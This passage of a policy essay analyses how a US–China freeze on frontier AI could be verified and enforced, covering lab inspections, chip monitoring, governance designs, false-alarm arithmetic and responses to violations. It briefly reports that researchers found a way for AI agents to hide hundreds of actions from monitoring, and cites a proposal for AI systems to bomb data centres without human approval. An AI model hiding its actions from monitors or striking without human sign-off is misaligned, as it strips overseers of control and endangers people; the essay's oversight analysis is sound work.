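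Searches may produce better evidence than interviews, since researchers need to write down their ideas and results. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection anywhere at short notice, and the host may not refuse. No member has ever used that right, which suggests that governments are reluctant to accuse one another formally.

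A government could also use these methods to harass its critics. Scher warns of political repression and the suppression of legitimate research, and considers whistleblowing one of the least dangerous methods in that respect.

### Watching laboratories that declare themselves

Organisations with the skills to do banned research would have to register and accept monitoring. The main monitoring methods differ greatly in how much an inspector could learn from them.

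| Method | What inspectors would get | Scher's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems screen code and experiment logs | Only suspicious passages | Among the best, if inspectors can be sure that it always runs and nobody can trick it |
| Resident auditors | A daily view of the work | High priority, and American nuclear plants have had them since 1978 |
| Monitoring software on work devices | Records of staff activity | Familiar technology, but outside oversight would be new |
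| Signed statements by several employees | A formal denial of banned work | Cheap, but ineffective against a highly competent adversary |
| Registration of research plans | A list of intended experiments | Prevents accidents and removes excuses, but the effects of research are hard to predict |
| Records on request | Selected notes, code and chip logs | Easier to accept than auditors, with weaker evidence |
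| Tests of finished models | Unexplained gains in ability | A reason to investigate, never proof |
| Review of training on monitored chips | The methods used in each run | Especially valuable |
| Screening of what users ask AI models to do | Signs that an AI system is doing banned research | Valuable, but only if it covers nearly all the relevant chips |

Reviewing training code is valuable because a secret team may have enough chips to invent a method but too few to exploit it. If the team took its method to a large monitored data centre, inspectors would see something unfamiliar in the code.

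Inspectors can recognise a new method only if they know which methods each company already had when the freeze began. Companies regard a list of those methods as their most valuable secret, and after a self-imposed freeze no outsider would have it. Scher mentions a signed ledger of software code, which an interim body could adapt. Each company would give the body a hash of all its code on the first day and reveal the code only if somebody later questioned whether a method was new. A developer planning its own freeze could make this record before anyone asked for it.

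### Inspectors inside the laboratory

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), Choussat and Khoja of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety think governments could verify a slowdown without new technology. Under their proposal for "whole-lab inspection", the United States and China would station inspectors in each other's frontier AI companies. The inspectors could read code, messages, work logs and records of chip use, but not change anything. They could also question staff and examine the data centres in person. Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of experiments, so giving inspectors access might require little more than new permissions.

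This access would let inspectors enforce fairly detailed rules. They could examine the jobs that used the most computing power, limit how long AI agents worked unattended, and check that no agent started a training run on its own.

A METR researcher's account on the blog Planned Obsolescence shows that outside evaluators get much less today. METR had to justify each question it asked companies for a report on the risk of losing control of AI, and it could not ask for a detailed description of the training process. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group within METR could discuss them. The researcher recalls a friend comparing this to a security audit in which the auditor asks whether anyone knows of an unlocked door instead of studying the building's blueprints.

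Resident inspectors would make a large banned training run in a declared laboratory very hard to hide, but they would have to rely on the company's own logs. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors use AI agents to search these logs, either the company's agents or trusted outside ones. Outside agents look safer, because METR and Redwood Research found a way for OpenAI's agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

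Choussat and Khoja also compare the task to counting nuclear warheads, which American and Russian inspectors did for decades. But a warhead is much easier to classify than an experiment, because two inspectors can read the same code and disagree about whether it is meant to make a model safer or more capable.

With this much access, each government's inspectors would also learn the other side's methods. Choussat and Khoja answer that such secrets leak anyway, through staff who change jobs, published papers and hacking. That is partly true, but an inspector with permission to read everything gets the current code rather than the fragments a thief gets. In Gan's model, a follower that can copy more catches up sooner, so whole-lab inspection could shorten the response window it was meant to protect.

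### Showing the research to everyone

Plan A, detailed in the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, would make nearly all frontier research public. Companies would train models only in research data centres that American and Chinese auditors monitored. The code, experiments and AI systems' written reasoning would go into a database that anyone could query. Model weights and some training data would stay secret. Members of the public could buy computing time in the data centres to run their own experiments.

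To prevent theft of the weights, the data centre would limit its outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and publish a copy of everything it sent. A thief who controlled the whole connection could still steal a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, in about 12 days. Protection would therefore depend mostly on people noticing the theft in the public copy.

Rival companies' researchers would have the skill and motive to search the database for violations. Anyone breaking the rules could not predict what these researchers would look for, whereas a small team of auditors might be overworked and easier to fool. Planned Obsolescence calls compliance checks under such a system "almost trivial", but acknowledges that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

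Some critics object that Plan A doesn't stop the search for more efficient learning methods. It regulates large computing clusters but lets researchers share ideas freely. Somebody might publish a method efficient enough to run a superhuman system on modest hardware, and controlling the large clusters would then be of little use.

The paper responds that the plan does slow this search. The two governments would directly limit companies' algorithmic progress and try to get most improvement from larger training runs instead. Publication would also remove much of the commercial reward, because competitors would see a discovery at once.

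This reply's point about rewards is weaker than its point about direct limits. Google published the Transformer openly, and many academics publish without hoping to keep a discovery to themselves. Direct limits bind companies in monitored data centres but not a small team elsewhere, so the reply depends on whether major advances need large computers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* supports Plan A on that point, although its small experiments could not test whether an undiscovered method would behave the same way.

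### What a rival would learn

Plan A also considers tighter arrangements, in which researchers and auditors work inside a guarded site. If they could go home, they would take much of what they had learned with them. If nobody could leave or send messages, far less information would leak, but the auditors' governments would know little about what was happening inside.

| Arrangement | What the rival government would see | Share of algorithms that would leak, by the *AI 2040 transparency plan* |
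|---|---|---|
| Automated code screening | Reports of suspected violations | No estimate |
| Whole-lab inspection | Code, messages, logs and experiments | No estimate |
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except weights and some data | About 67% |
| Guarded site that people can leave | Approved reports and whatever its auditors remember | About 47% |
| Sealed site | Very little | About 14% |
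| Ban on research that needs large amounts of computing | Chip declarations and the results of site visits | No new large-scale discoveries to leak |

The percentages are very rough guesses, and the authors say they are not security experts. They still recommend total transparency because they fear bad regulation more than covert projects. Outside scientists could check companies' arguments that a new model is safe, and more of them could do safety research on the latest systems.

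Much of that case no longer applies in a complete capability freeze, because there are no new frontier models to approve. Outside researchers would still benefit from access to existing models, but a body could arrange that without publishing the code that made them. For an interim body, a broad ban with resident auditors and automated code screening seems better than total transparency. A broad ban is easier to check than a list of forbidden topics, and it gives rivals fewer reasons to demand one another's algorithms.

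### Small teams

A broad ban would be hardest to enforce on small experiments. Scher cites research finding that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. He estimates the total computation at around 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s could do in less than four days. The MIRI draft lets anyone keep 16 without monitoring. A lower limit would not help much, because Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight.

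But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and a team with eight chips can't easily tell which will work without a larger cluster. An interim body could therefore tolerate some undetected small-scale research as long as it controlled the large clusters. The serious danger is that a government with its own hidden chips collects the small teams' results.

### Research done by AI systems

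Interviews and whistleblowers are useful only while research needs people. Once AI systems can do the work, a secret project needs chips and a copy of a capable model but hardly any specialists who might reveal it. Capping human research would then achieve much less.

Tadepalli models what happens when AI systems improve AI while the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed. Progress keeps accelerating in 49 per cent of his simulations. He stresses that this figure isn't a probability, and the model leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments and training. Epoch AI leans against expecting a runaway acceleration because such a shortage could slow progress. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* finds good evidence that AI research is moving rapidly towards automation, but less understanding of how much this would speed up progress.

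Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Inspectors could screen everything that AI agents did on declared chips and limit the computing power that companies devoted to them. Scher also suggests preventing anyone from building models that can do AI research, for instance by allowing no more than 5 per cent computer code in the training data. That rule works only if it takes effect before such models exist, because a freeze keeps existing models in use and testers can't yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do. A late freeze would therefore be harder to verify than an early one, even with the same inspectors and rules.

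### Safety research that also raises capability

A total ban on AI research would also stop the safety work that a freeze is meant to make time for. Choussat and Khoja would permit training that makes models harder to manipulate or less likely to misbehave, and inspectors would then measure any rise in general ability. These measurements should catch large side effects, but they would not settle whether to allow work such as an example in the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a new design that is easier for humans to interpret but also learns from less data.

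If such projects were registered in advance, the argument would at least take place before the work had produced anything. An interim body could also require that the results be shared with both sides. Capability might still rise, but neither government would gain a lead from it, and in Gan's model, matched safety research makes a truce last longer. Sharing the results wouldn't make a dangerous method safe, so the body would still have to refuse some projects with real safety benefits.

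### A state programme with no declared laboratory

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for all these methods. A government could test ideas and run AI researchers there without any inspector seeing a log. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the plan's team expects to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the team disagreed about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

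Choussat and Khoja propose finding hidden projects by auditing chip suppliers and comparing their sales with declared holdings. That might expose a very large project, but it can't rule out a project with 10,000 chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten think a government could conceal. Such a project could use its discoveries on its own chips, without a monitored data centre. It could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than ten months. If its researchers tripled efficiency every year while everyone else made no progress, after three years that run would be equivalent to 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP at the old efficiency.

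## Who runs the body and how it answers a violation

If a whistleblower revealed such a programme, somebody would have to judge the evidence and somebody would have to act on it. MIRI has drafted two arrangements for this, and Plan A contains a third. The three arrangements differ mainly in how much power they leave with the American and Chinese governments.

### Three ways to run the body

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI's earlier draft from *If Anyone Builds It*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency, much like the agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical plants. Each member state would have one vote in a yearly conference. A 15-member council, made up of the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states, would supervise the agency's own inspectors. No member would have a veto, and eight votes would be enough to order a challenge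 inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, even if the United States and China both voted against it.

The November 2025 agreement by Scher and colleagues kept most of the earlier draft's technical rules but changed who was in charge. The council begins with two members, the United States and China, and can act only if both agree. Their intelligence services do most of the investigating. A technical body between the two governments sets standards, collects declarations and passes everything it learns to both. A training run above 10^22 FLOP can't start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing. Under the earlier draft, a developer could go ahead if the agency had neither replied within 30 days nor asked for more time.

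Plan A's consortium is the least formal of the three. Other countries join as what Astral Codex Ten calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who follow the rules in exchange for access to AI systems and a share of the wealth. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that can keep learning after release. Chinese regulators are content with this, but American regulators want a ban. The two presidents "bargain and threaten" until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

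| | Central agency (MIRI's earlier draft) | Coalition (November 2025) | Plan A's consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | All states that join, with a council of 15 | All states that join, with a council of two that can add others | The United States and China, with others as observers |
| Voting | Majority, no veto | Consensus, so each council member has a veto | Bargaining, in which stronger countries count for more |
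| Staff | The agency's own inspectors | A technical staff, plus American and Chinese inspectors | Auditors whom each country sends to the other |
| Funding | Dues from all members, on a scale based on the UN's | Dues from council members | Astral Codex Ten mentions no common budget |
| Intelligence | Governments volunteer it, and the agency shares little about declared training | The two governments gather it and see all the body's files | Each government's own, plus published research |
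| Who declares a breach | A majority of the council | Both council members together | Each government for itself |

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the consortium has almost no procedure for settling disputes between governments, other than destroying each other's computing power. An author of Plan A replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and thought even a loose arrangement was better than none.

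MIRI's second design would not settle a dispute between the United States and China, because its two-member council decides by consensus and has no tiebreaker. However, the existing limits would stay in place while the two countries argued.

### Why MIRI gave up the central agency

Scher and colleagues expect the American and Chinese governments to want to rely on their own analysis, regardless of what an international staff told them. Giving that staff an intelligence service good enough to satisfy both governments would be unprecedented. It would probably be unnecessary too, because each government already has a strong motive to watch for a rival's superintelligence project. A small council can also change the rules faster.

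American and Soviet negotiators also left verification of their missile treaties to the two countries. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes one of these treaties, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, as perhaps the existing agreement closest to a limit on AI.

The later design suits an interim body better because the body could borrow trained people instead of recruiting inspectors in the few months it has to begin work. The design would also avoid a conference where every state has a vote and Taiwan's membership would immediately cause a dispute. Inspectors would still have to work in Taiwan's chip factories. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA, which inspects Taiwanese nuclear sites under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

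The drawback is that no neutral party controls the evidence. If American spies found a hidden Chinese data centre, the Chinese government could call the finding a fabrication, and the body's technical staff would have few ways to check it. UNSCOM lost much of its credibility in Iraq by depending on governments in this way. An interim body would need at least a few inspectors and analysts of its own, enough to test a claim brought by one side.

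The veto over large training runs is useful because the freeze stays in place if the two governments disagree. But a veto is harmful when one government accuses the other of a violation. The November agreement applies the same rule to challenge inspections and findings of breach, with no exception for a council member under suspicion, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory.

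Loosening a limit should require both governments' consent, but either one should be able to start an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes close to this, since a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Both MIRI drafts cap challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country, which would keep either side from using them to harass the other. The inspected country must also approve the individual inspectors, so the body would need an agreed list of inspectors before the first suspected violation.

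### From an alarm to a response

In January 1961, during the Geneva talks on a nuclear test ban, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued in a Foreign Affairs article, "After Detection—What?", that a government tempted to cheat worries less about being caught than about how the injured country will respond. That country may doubt the evidence, want to avoid the expense of rearming, or prefer not to admit that its treaty has failed. A cheater who foresees this has little reason to fear inspectors. The weak response to Germany's open rearmament in 1935 fits his argument.

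Much of the work on AI verification still stops at detection, which is where Iklé began. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their survey doesn't specify what response would deter a violation. Gan does address the response, and notes that even when monitoring reveals a secret advance, the cheater can still be better off than if it had complied.

In Gan's model, a paused leader is exposed for as long as it takes to detect a violation and carry out a response, or until the agreed pause ends if that comes sooner. To restart while still ahead, the leader needs that exposure to be shorter than the follower's catch-up time. The catch-up time shrinks as chips accumulate, so a fixed deadline for responding becomes inadequate. In Gan's main example, a rule that allowed eight months for detection and response would be just fast enough a year into a mutual pause, when the window is 8.61 months,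 but too slow six months later, when it is 7.10 months.

A response has four stages: detecting a suspicious signal, establishing who is responsible, deciding what to do and doing it. Detection can take anywhere from seconds, for a current sensor at a declared site, to years. In Gan's main example, inspectors take 18 months on average to find a secret programme, under the most intensive monitoring the parties would pay for.

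The remaining stages depend largely on the rules. The next table shows how one alarm is handled if the procedure works smoothly. The five days and the 24 hours come from the MIRI drafts, and the month for restarting comes from one of Gan's variants. The other figures are guesses.

| Stage | What happens | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Analysts rule out a faulty sensor or a clerical error | 3 |
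| Attribution | The suspected government receives notice and explains itself | 5 |
| Decision | The council orders a challenge inspection | 2 |
| Attribution | The host lets inspectors in | 1 |
| Attribution | Inspectors examine the chips, logs and staff | 7 |
| Decision | The body reports and governments choose a response | 4 |
| Action | The other side restarts its own programme | 30 |
| Total | | 52 |

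A delay of 52 days, or 1.7 months, uses up a good part of the window, though it looks quick by diplomatic standards. Adding it to Gan's critical window of 6.89 months raises the necessary catch-up time to 8.6 months. A mutual pause would then last until about month 12 instead of month 18.9, and a successor to a self-imposed freeze would have to be working by about month 3.4 instead of month 5.1.

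If the two governments argued for another three months over whether to admit inspectors, a mutual pause would be supportable for little more than a month. A deadline for explanations is therefore useful only if missing it has a consequence, such as an automatic inspection.

The other side would save time by preparing to restart while the inspection is under way. If it began on day 3, it could be ready by day 33, which would extend the supportable pause to roughly month 14. Such preparations could themselves look like a breakout, so the rules should openly permit them and let the body monitor them. Otherwise the more scrupulous side could be caught as unprepared as the United States was in 1961.

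### When the alarm is wrong

Unlike the inspectors in Gan's model, real ones will raise false alarms. Because violations are presumably rare, most early alarms may be false even if the inspectors are skilled.

Suppose a country has a 2 per cent chance of violating the truce in any quarter. The monitoring system detects 80 per cent of violations but also raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of quarters in which the country complies. Over 1,000 quarters there would be 20 violations, and the system would detect 16 of them. It would also raise 49 false alarms in the other 980 quarters. Only 16 of the 65 alarms, or about one in four, would correspond to a real violation.

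False alarms would also come fairly soon. If two countries were under inspection and both complied, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 34 per cent in the first year (1 − 0.95^8) and 56 per cent within two years. A truce that collapsed at the first alarm would probably not last long enough to be useful.

If a second inspection is truly independent and has the same error rates, it would confirm about 13 of the 16 real violations and only two or three of the 49 false alarms, so a confirmed alarm would be right 84 per cent of the time. But requiring confirmation also lowers the share of violations caught from 80 to 64 per cent. If the first inspection raises an alarm and the second finds nothing, there is still a 6 per cent chance of a violation, three times the chance before the first inspection, which justifies keeping the file open.

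It is hard to make the two teams' checks independent. If the second team repeated half of the first team's false alarms because both relied on the same faulty customs record, only about one in three confirmed alarms would be correct. The second team should therefore use a different kind of evidence, for instance by following up a suspicious sensor reading with staff interviews and a search of the building.

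Gan's payoffs give a rough idea of how sure a government should be before it restarts. Restarting ends the truce and is worth 1.0 whether or not the rival cheated. Waiting is worth 2.5 if the rival is innocent and 0.6 if it is guilty. With a probability p of guilt, restarting is better when

1.0 > 0.6p + 2.5(1 − p),

which means when p is above 79 per cent. A single alarm, at 25 per cent, falls far short of this, while an independently confirmed one just passes. The exact threshold depends on Gan's payoffs, but any government that values the truce will have one well above 25 per cent.

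Governments first need responses that do little harm if the alarm turns out to be false. After a first alarm, the suspected party could preserve its logs, admit a second team of inspectors and switch off the suspect chips. After confirmation, the other side could begin a limited restart or demand that more chips stay off. A refusal to admit the second team should also count as evidence, because a guilty government has more reason to refuse, though an innocent one may refuse to protect military secrets.

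The November agreement provides some of these lesser measures. Its council can require more monitoring, call for sanctions or order a party to give up hardware. The head of the technical body can also tighten the limits at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it. That power seems well suited to the weeks after an alarm is raised but before it is confirmed.

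### Restarting and sanctions

Restarting capability development is the response a cheater should find most believable, because the injured country needs nobody's permission and, under Gan's payoffs, gains by doing it. Only states and their companies could restart, but the body could certify that the other side broke the truce first, so that third countries didn't treat the restart as the original violation.

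Restarting AI development in response to a violation would abandon the freeze it is meant to protect, and the race would resume with more chips than before. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates how much faster AI progress would then be under Plan A, which pauses software improvements while computing power keeps growing. The essay uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing power makes runaway AI progress about five times as fast. Plan A would multiply the world's computing power by about 100 by 2033 and by another 100 by 2040. A transition that would have taken a year could then take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

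The effect is smaller over a short freeze but still serious. If computing power doubled every six months for two years, as Gan assumes, it would grow 16-fold. By the same rule, a transition that would otherwise have taken a year would take less than two months. A limited restart, in which the injured side does only as much forbidden training as inspectors think the cheater has done, might preserve part of the truce. That amount would be hard to estimate, and each side would probably round up in its own favour.

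Sanctions are slower and safer than force. Governments know how to impose them, can tighten them gradually and can lift them if the accusation proves false. Both MIRI drafts list trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans as steps to try before force. An interim body could recommend sanctions, but states would have to apply them. Either great power would veto a UN resolution against itself, so the other and its allies would have to act on their own.

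Sanctions are poorly suited to stopping a breakout that might succeed within months. Cutting off new chips doesn't affect the ones a cheater already has, and economic pressure takes time to change a government's mind. Inspectors may also lose access in response to sanctions, as happened in Iran in 2025. Sanctions make more sense against a third country or a company that supplies a secret project, where the two main powers agree and the project is further from success.

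### Chips that need a rival's permission

A quicker response would be to stop the cheater's chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists kill switches among the controls governments could put in data centres. Plan A would go further and make each country's chips depend on encrypted "continue" messages from its rival. Forethought describes placing American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could also destroy them. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, chips built after the deal would be at risk in this way, so a country that broke the deal would lose the new computing power that might have made cheating worthwhile.

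Forethought doubts that a government would respond to a violation by cutting off the other side's chips. If the United States broke the deal, China could cut off the American chips and lose its own in return, or keep its chips and race. Cutting them off would be certain to do enormous economic damage. It would also weaken China's relative position, because the stocks that both countries keep outside the scheme date from before the deal, when America's lead was larger. In the plan's figures for 2040, China has more than half as much computing power as the United States before the mutual destruction and about a tenth as much after it. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to start the destruction, but under this plan the same reluctance would protect a country that broke the deal.

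A government could also use the switch as a weapon in an unrelated quarrel. The *AI 2040* critique points out that a country whose economy depended less on AI chips might gain by shutting down everyone's chips. It adds that the sign of a dangerous AI project might be a disputed judgement by experts, unlike a missile launch, which radar can detect.

Dividing the keys among several states would reduce this danger. Suppose chips needed regular approval from any three of five key holders, for instance the two governments, the interim body and two other countries. No single government could then stop the chips, and a holder that cheated would need approval from two others to keep its own chips running. The body would have some direct power for the first time, although it could block approval only if two other holders also withheld theirs. The holders could also respond to a suspected violation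 by temporarily halting one site, which would do far less harm than destruction if the alarm were false.

Suitable chips would take years to develop and install, so an interim body would have to start with cruder methods, such as locks that inspectors put on the power supply of racks that are supposed to be off. A government could break those locks, but inspectors would know at once.

Forethought suggests that, as the stock of chips grew, highly reliable AI systems might bomb data centres after a violation without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but the systems would have to be extremely reliable. To keep the chance of a wrongful attack on either of two countries below 1 per cent over ten years, the false-alarm rate could be no higher than about one in 8,000 country-quarters. The 5 per cent rate in the earlier example is 400 times too high.

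### Sabotage and force

States can attack a rival's AI project without any agreement. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any country that tried to dominate its rivals through AI would expect them to disrupt its project, first by secretly degrading its training runs and, if necessary, by physically damaging its data centres. The proposal includes clear warnings about what would provoke each step, data centres far from cities, and enough openness for rivals to see what is going on inside.

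MIRI's drafts would write something similar into law. Any member with "credible evidence" of a project aimed at superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. In an emergency, it would not have to try milder measures first. It would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was over. The council would review the action only afterwards, and in the two-member version, a council member that had attacked could veto any criticism of itself.

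The case for including force is that other responses may be too slow or too weak to stop a determined government, and that a threat understood by everyone in advance is less likely to be misjudged. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the June 2025 air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites as precedents. But the strikes left inspectors unable to account for Iran's enriched uranium, and an attack on a data centre might similarly destroy the chips while copies of the model survived elsewhere.

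The risk of escalation is far greater between two nuclear powers than it was with Iran. The drafts ask members not to treat a justified attack as a provocation or to retaliate, but a government that had lost its most valuable data centres would find that promise very hard to keep. Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war, but if it is mistaken for an ordinary fault, it delays the project without deterring anyone.

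An interim body should not help plan or carry out attacks. It could publish its evidence before an attack and, if the country still let inspectors in, confirm afterwards that the forbidden work had stopped. Its records would still be a problem, because an accurate inventory of data centres is also a list of targets. A government that feared sabotage would have another reason to leave its best site off the inventory.

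## What the United States and China would have to accept

Long before AI, governments feared that inspectors would give away their secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this problem is the main reason arms control is so rare, even though weapons are expensive and two rivals would usually both gain by building fewer. In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), they argue that inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but not so much that the inspected country becomes less secure. If no level of inspection does both, the rivals keep arming. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after 1991, in the great powers' competition between the world wars and in the Cold War, which together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

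AI is especially hard to limit by agreement. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in "Dual Use Deception" (2023) that countries find it easier to limit a technology if inspectors can readily tell military from civilian use, and if it isn't spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI chips meet neither condition. To find out what a cluster was doing, an inspector might have to look at a company's products, its customers' data and perhaps a defence ministry's work.

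Negotiators have sometimes made inspections acceptable by restricting what inspectors see. Under a 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years outside the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They checked anything leaving the plant that was large enough to hold a banned missile, but they did not tour the production lines. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper, finds some precedent for AI in the later START treaties, because the two superpowers accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

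The closest equivalent for AI is a seal on a rack of switched-off chips, which tells inspectors almost nothing about the owner's work. Inspectors with access to a laboratory's code would learn nearly everything about its work. If they took home enough information to double the rate at which a follower copies the leader, the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about eight, according to the simplest version of Gan's formula.

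### What each side would give up

The United States would expose more research than China would. Its leading developers are private companies with valuable methods to protect, and Chinese inspectors would be especially unwelcome. When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty gives members no such right. The same exception in an AI agreement would keep inspectors out of the military data centres that a rival most wanted to see.

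China's most sensitive information may be about its hardware. Some of its advanced chips were smuggled in, so an honest declaration would show American officials which export controls had failed and perhaps which companies were responsible. It would also reveal how far behind China was, much as Khrushchev feared inspectors would reveal Soviet weakness. The United States would probably have to promise not to use the declarations to enforce its export controls, and China would need a reason to believe that promise.

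A freeze would also hold China in second place. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that during a summit in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it "of utmost importance" for his country to keep its lead in AI, and said China wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that by accepting a freeze, China would be helping the United States stay ahead. Letting China catch up before it had to stop would remove that objection, but it would also remove the response window.

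The more practical compensation is access to existing AI systems or chips. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump suggested on Fox News in November that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. An offer tied to continued compliance would give China something to lose, though the chips would have to go to monitored sites.

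Each government would also have to believe that the other's promise would outlast its leader. An American treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The president can make an agreement alone and start it sooner, but a successor can abandon it, as Trump abandoned the Iran deal. In Shenzhen in November, Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. That offers little assurance for an agreement that has to last beyond January 2029, when Trump's term ends.

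### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

Even governments that wanted the same result could disagree about who should move first. In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to a new UN commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all the dangerous stages of atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were agreed and working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator.

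Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and would work out the controls separately. He also insisted on keeping the veto. The commission approved the American approach at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan got no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

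Either order would have left one side exposed during the transition. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign surveyors while the United States still had its bombs, two of which it exploded at Bikini Atoll that July, during the talks. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its advantage before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb. The Soviet Union was building one. Stalin had ordered an all-out programme the previous August, so he might well have refused any plan, however carefully arranged.

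A country that leads in AI and freezes its own work before any controls exist has already accepted something close to Gromyko's proposal for atomic weapons, which put the ban before the controls. When asked to place the freeze under a shared body, it will probably demand inspectors in its rival's data centres first. The rival will suspect a second Baruch Plan, in which it opens up to inspection while the leader keeps its advantage.

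The country leading in AI has an easier choice than the United States had in 1946, because it would not have to destroy anything. It would keep its chips and model weights and could resume work if the talks failed. That makes stopping first less dangerous, but also less valuable to the rival, who knows how quickly the leader could start again.

The two governments could reduce the problem by exchanging small, matched steps, starting with those that are easiest to undo. Each could halt its largest training runs and let the other's inspectors seal some of the idle chips, which could be turned back on later. They could then exchange lists of the chips at their biggest sites, most of which have already been found by satellite. Next, each would give the other access to its network cables and power supplies. They would share code and experiment logs last, because a rival can't be made to forget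 an algorithm. The first step would have to come within weeks, while the leading country still had a lead to protect.

### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. At the White House in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House called both "super intelligence" measures, using Trump's preferred name for AI. It wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

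The channel needs a lot of preparation before it can be useful. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the American international broadcaster VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country.

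Bessent described the next stage in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command. The purpose was partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences.

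In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on guardrails but gave no terms, and VOA's later account does not mention such an agreement.

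None of these measures limits what either country may develop or lets inspectors into a building, but they could still help an interim body. Shared testing methods would make it easier to agree on whether a model had become more capable, and a government could use the incident channel to explain a suspicious signal before its rival reacted.

Neither government has shown any public interest in slowing down. Days before the September summit, Trump promised not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). At Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called AI "almost completely good", but he also said that "we have to watch it". *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*, published by the Albanian news site Mesazhi, reported in September that both governments had rejected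 calls to slow AI development. That report is weak evidence of Beijing's position. Xi's remarks in Shenzhen were about safety and control, and they are compatible with several policies on speed.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it to do so. If this is right, China would lose less by joining a truce than Gan's model implies. But even if China is not racing to superintelligence, ordinary commercial competition among its companies could be enough for it to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

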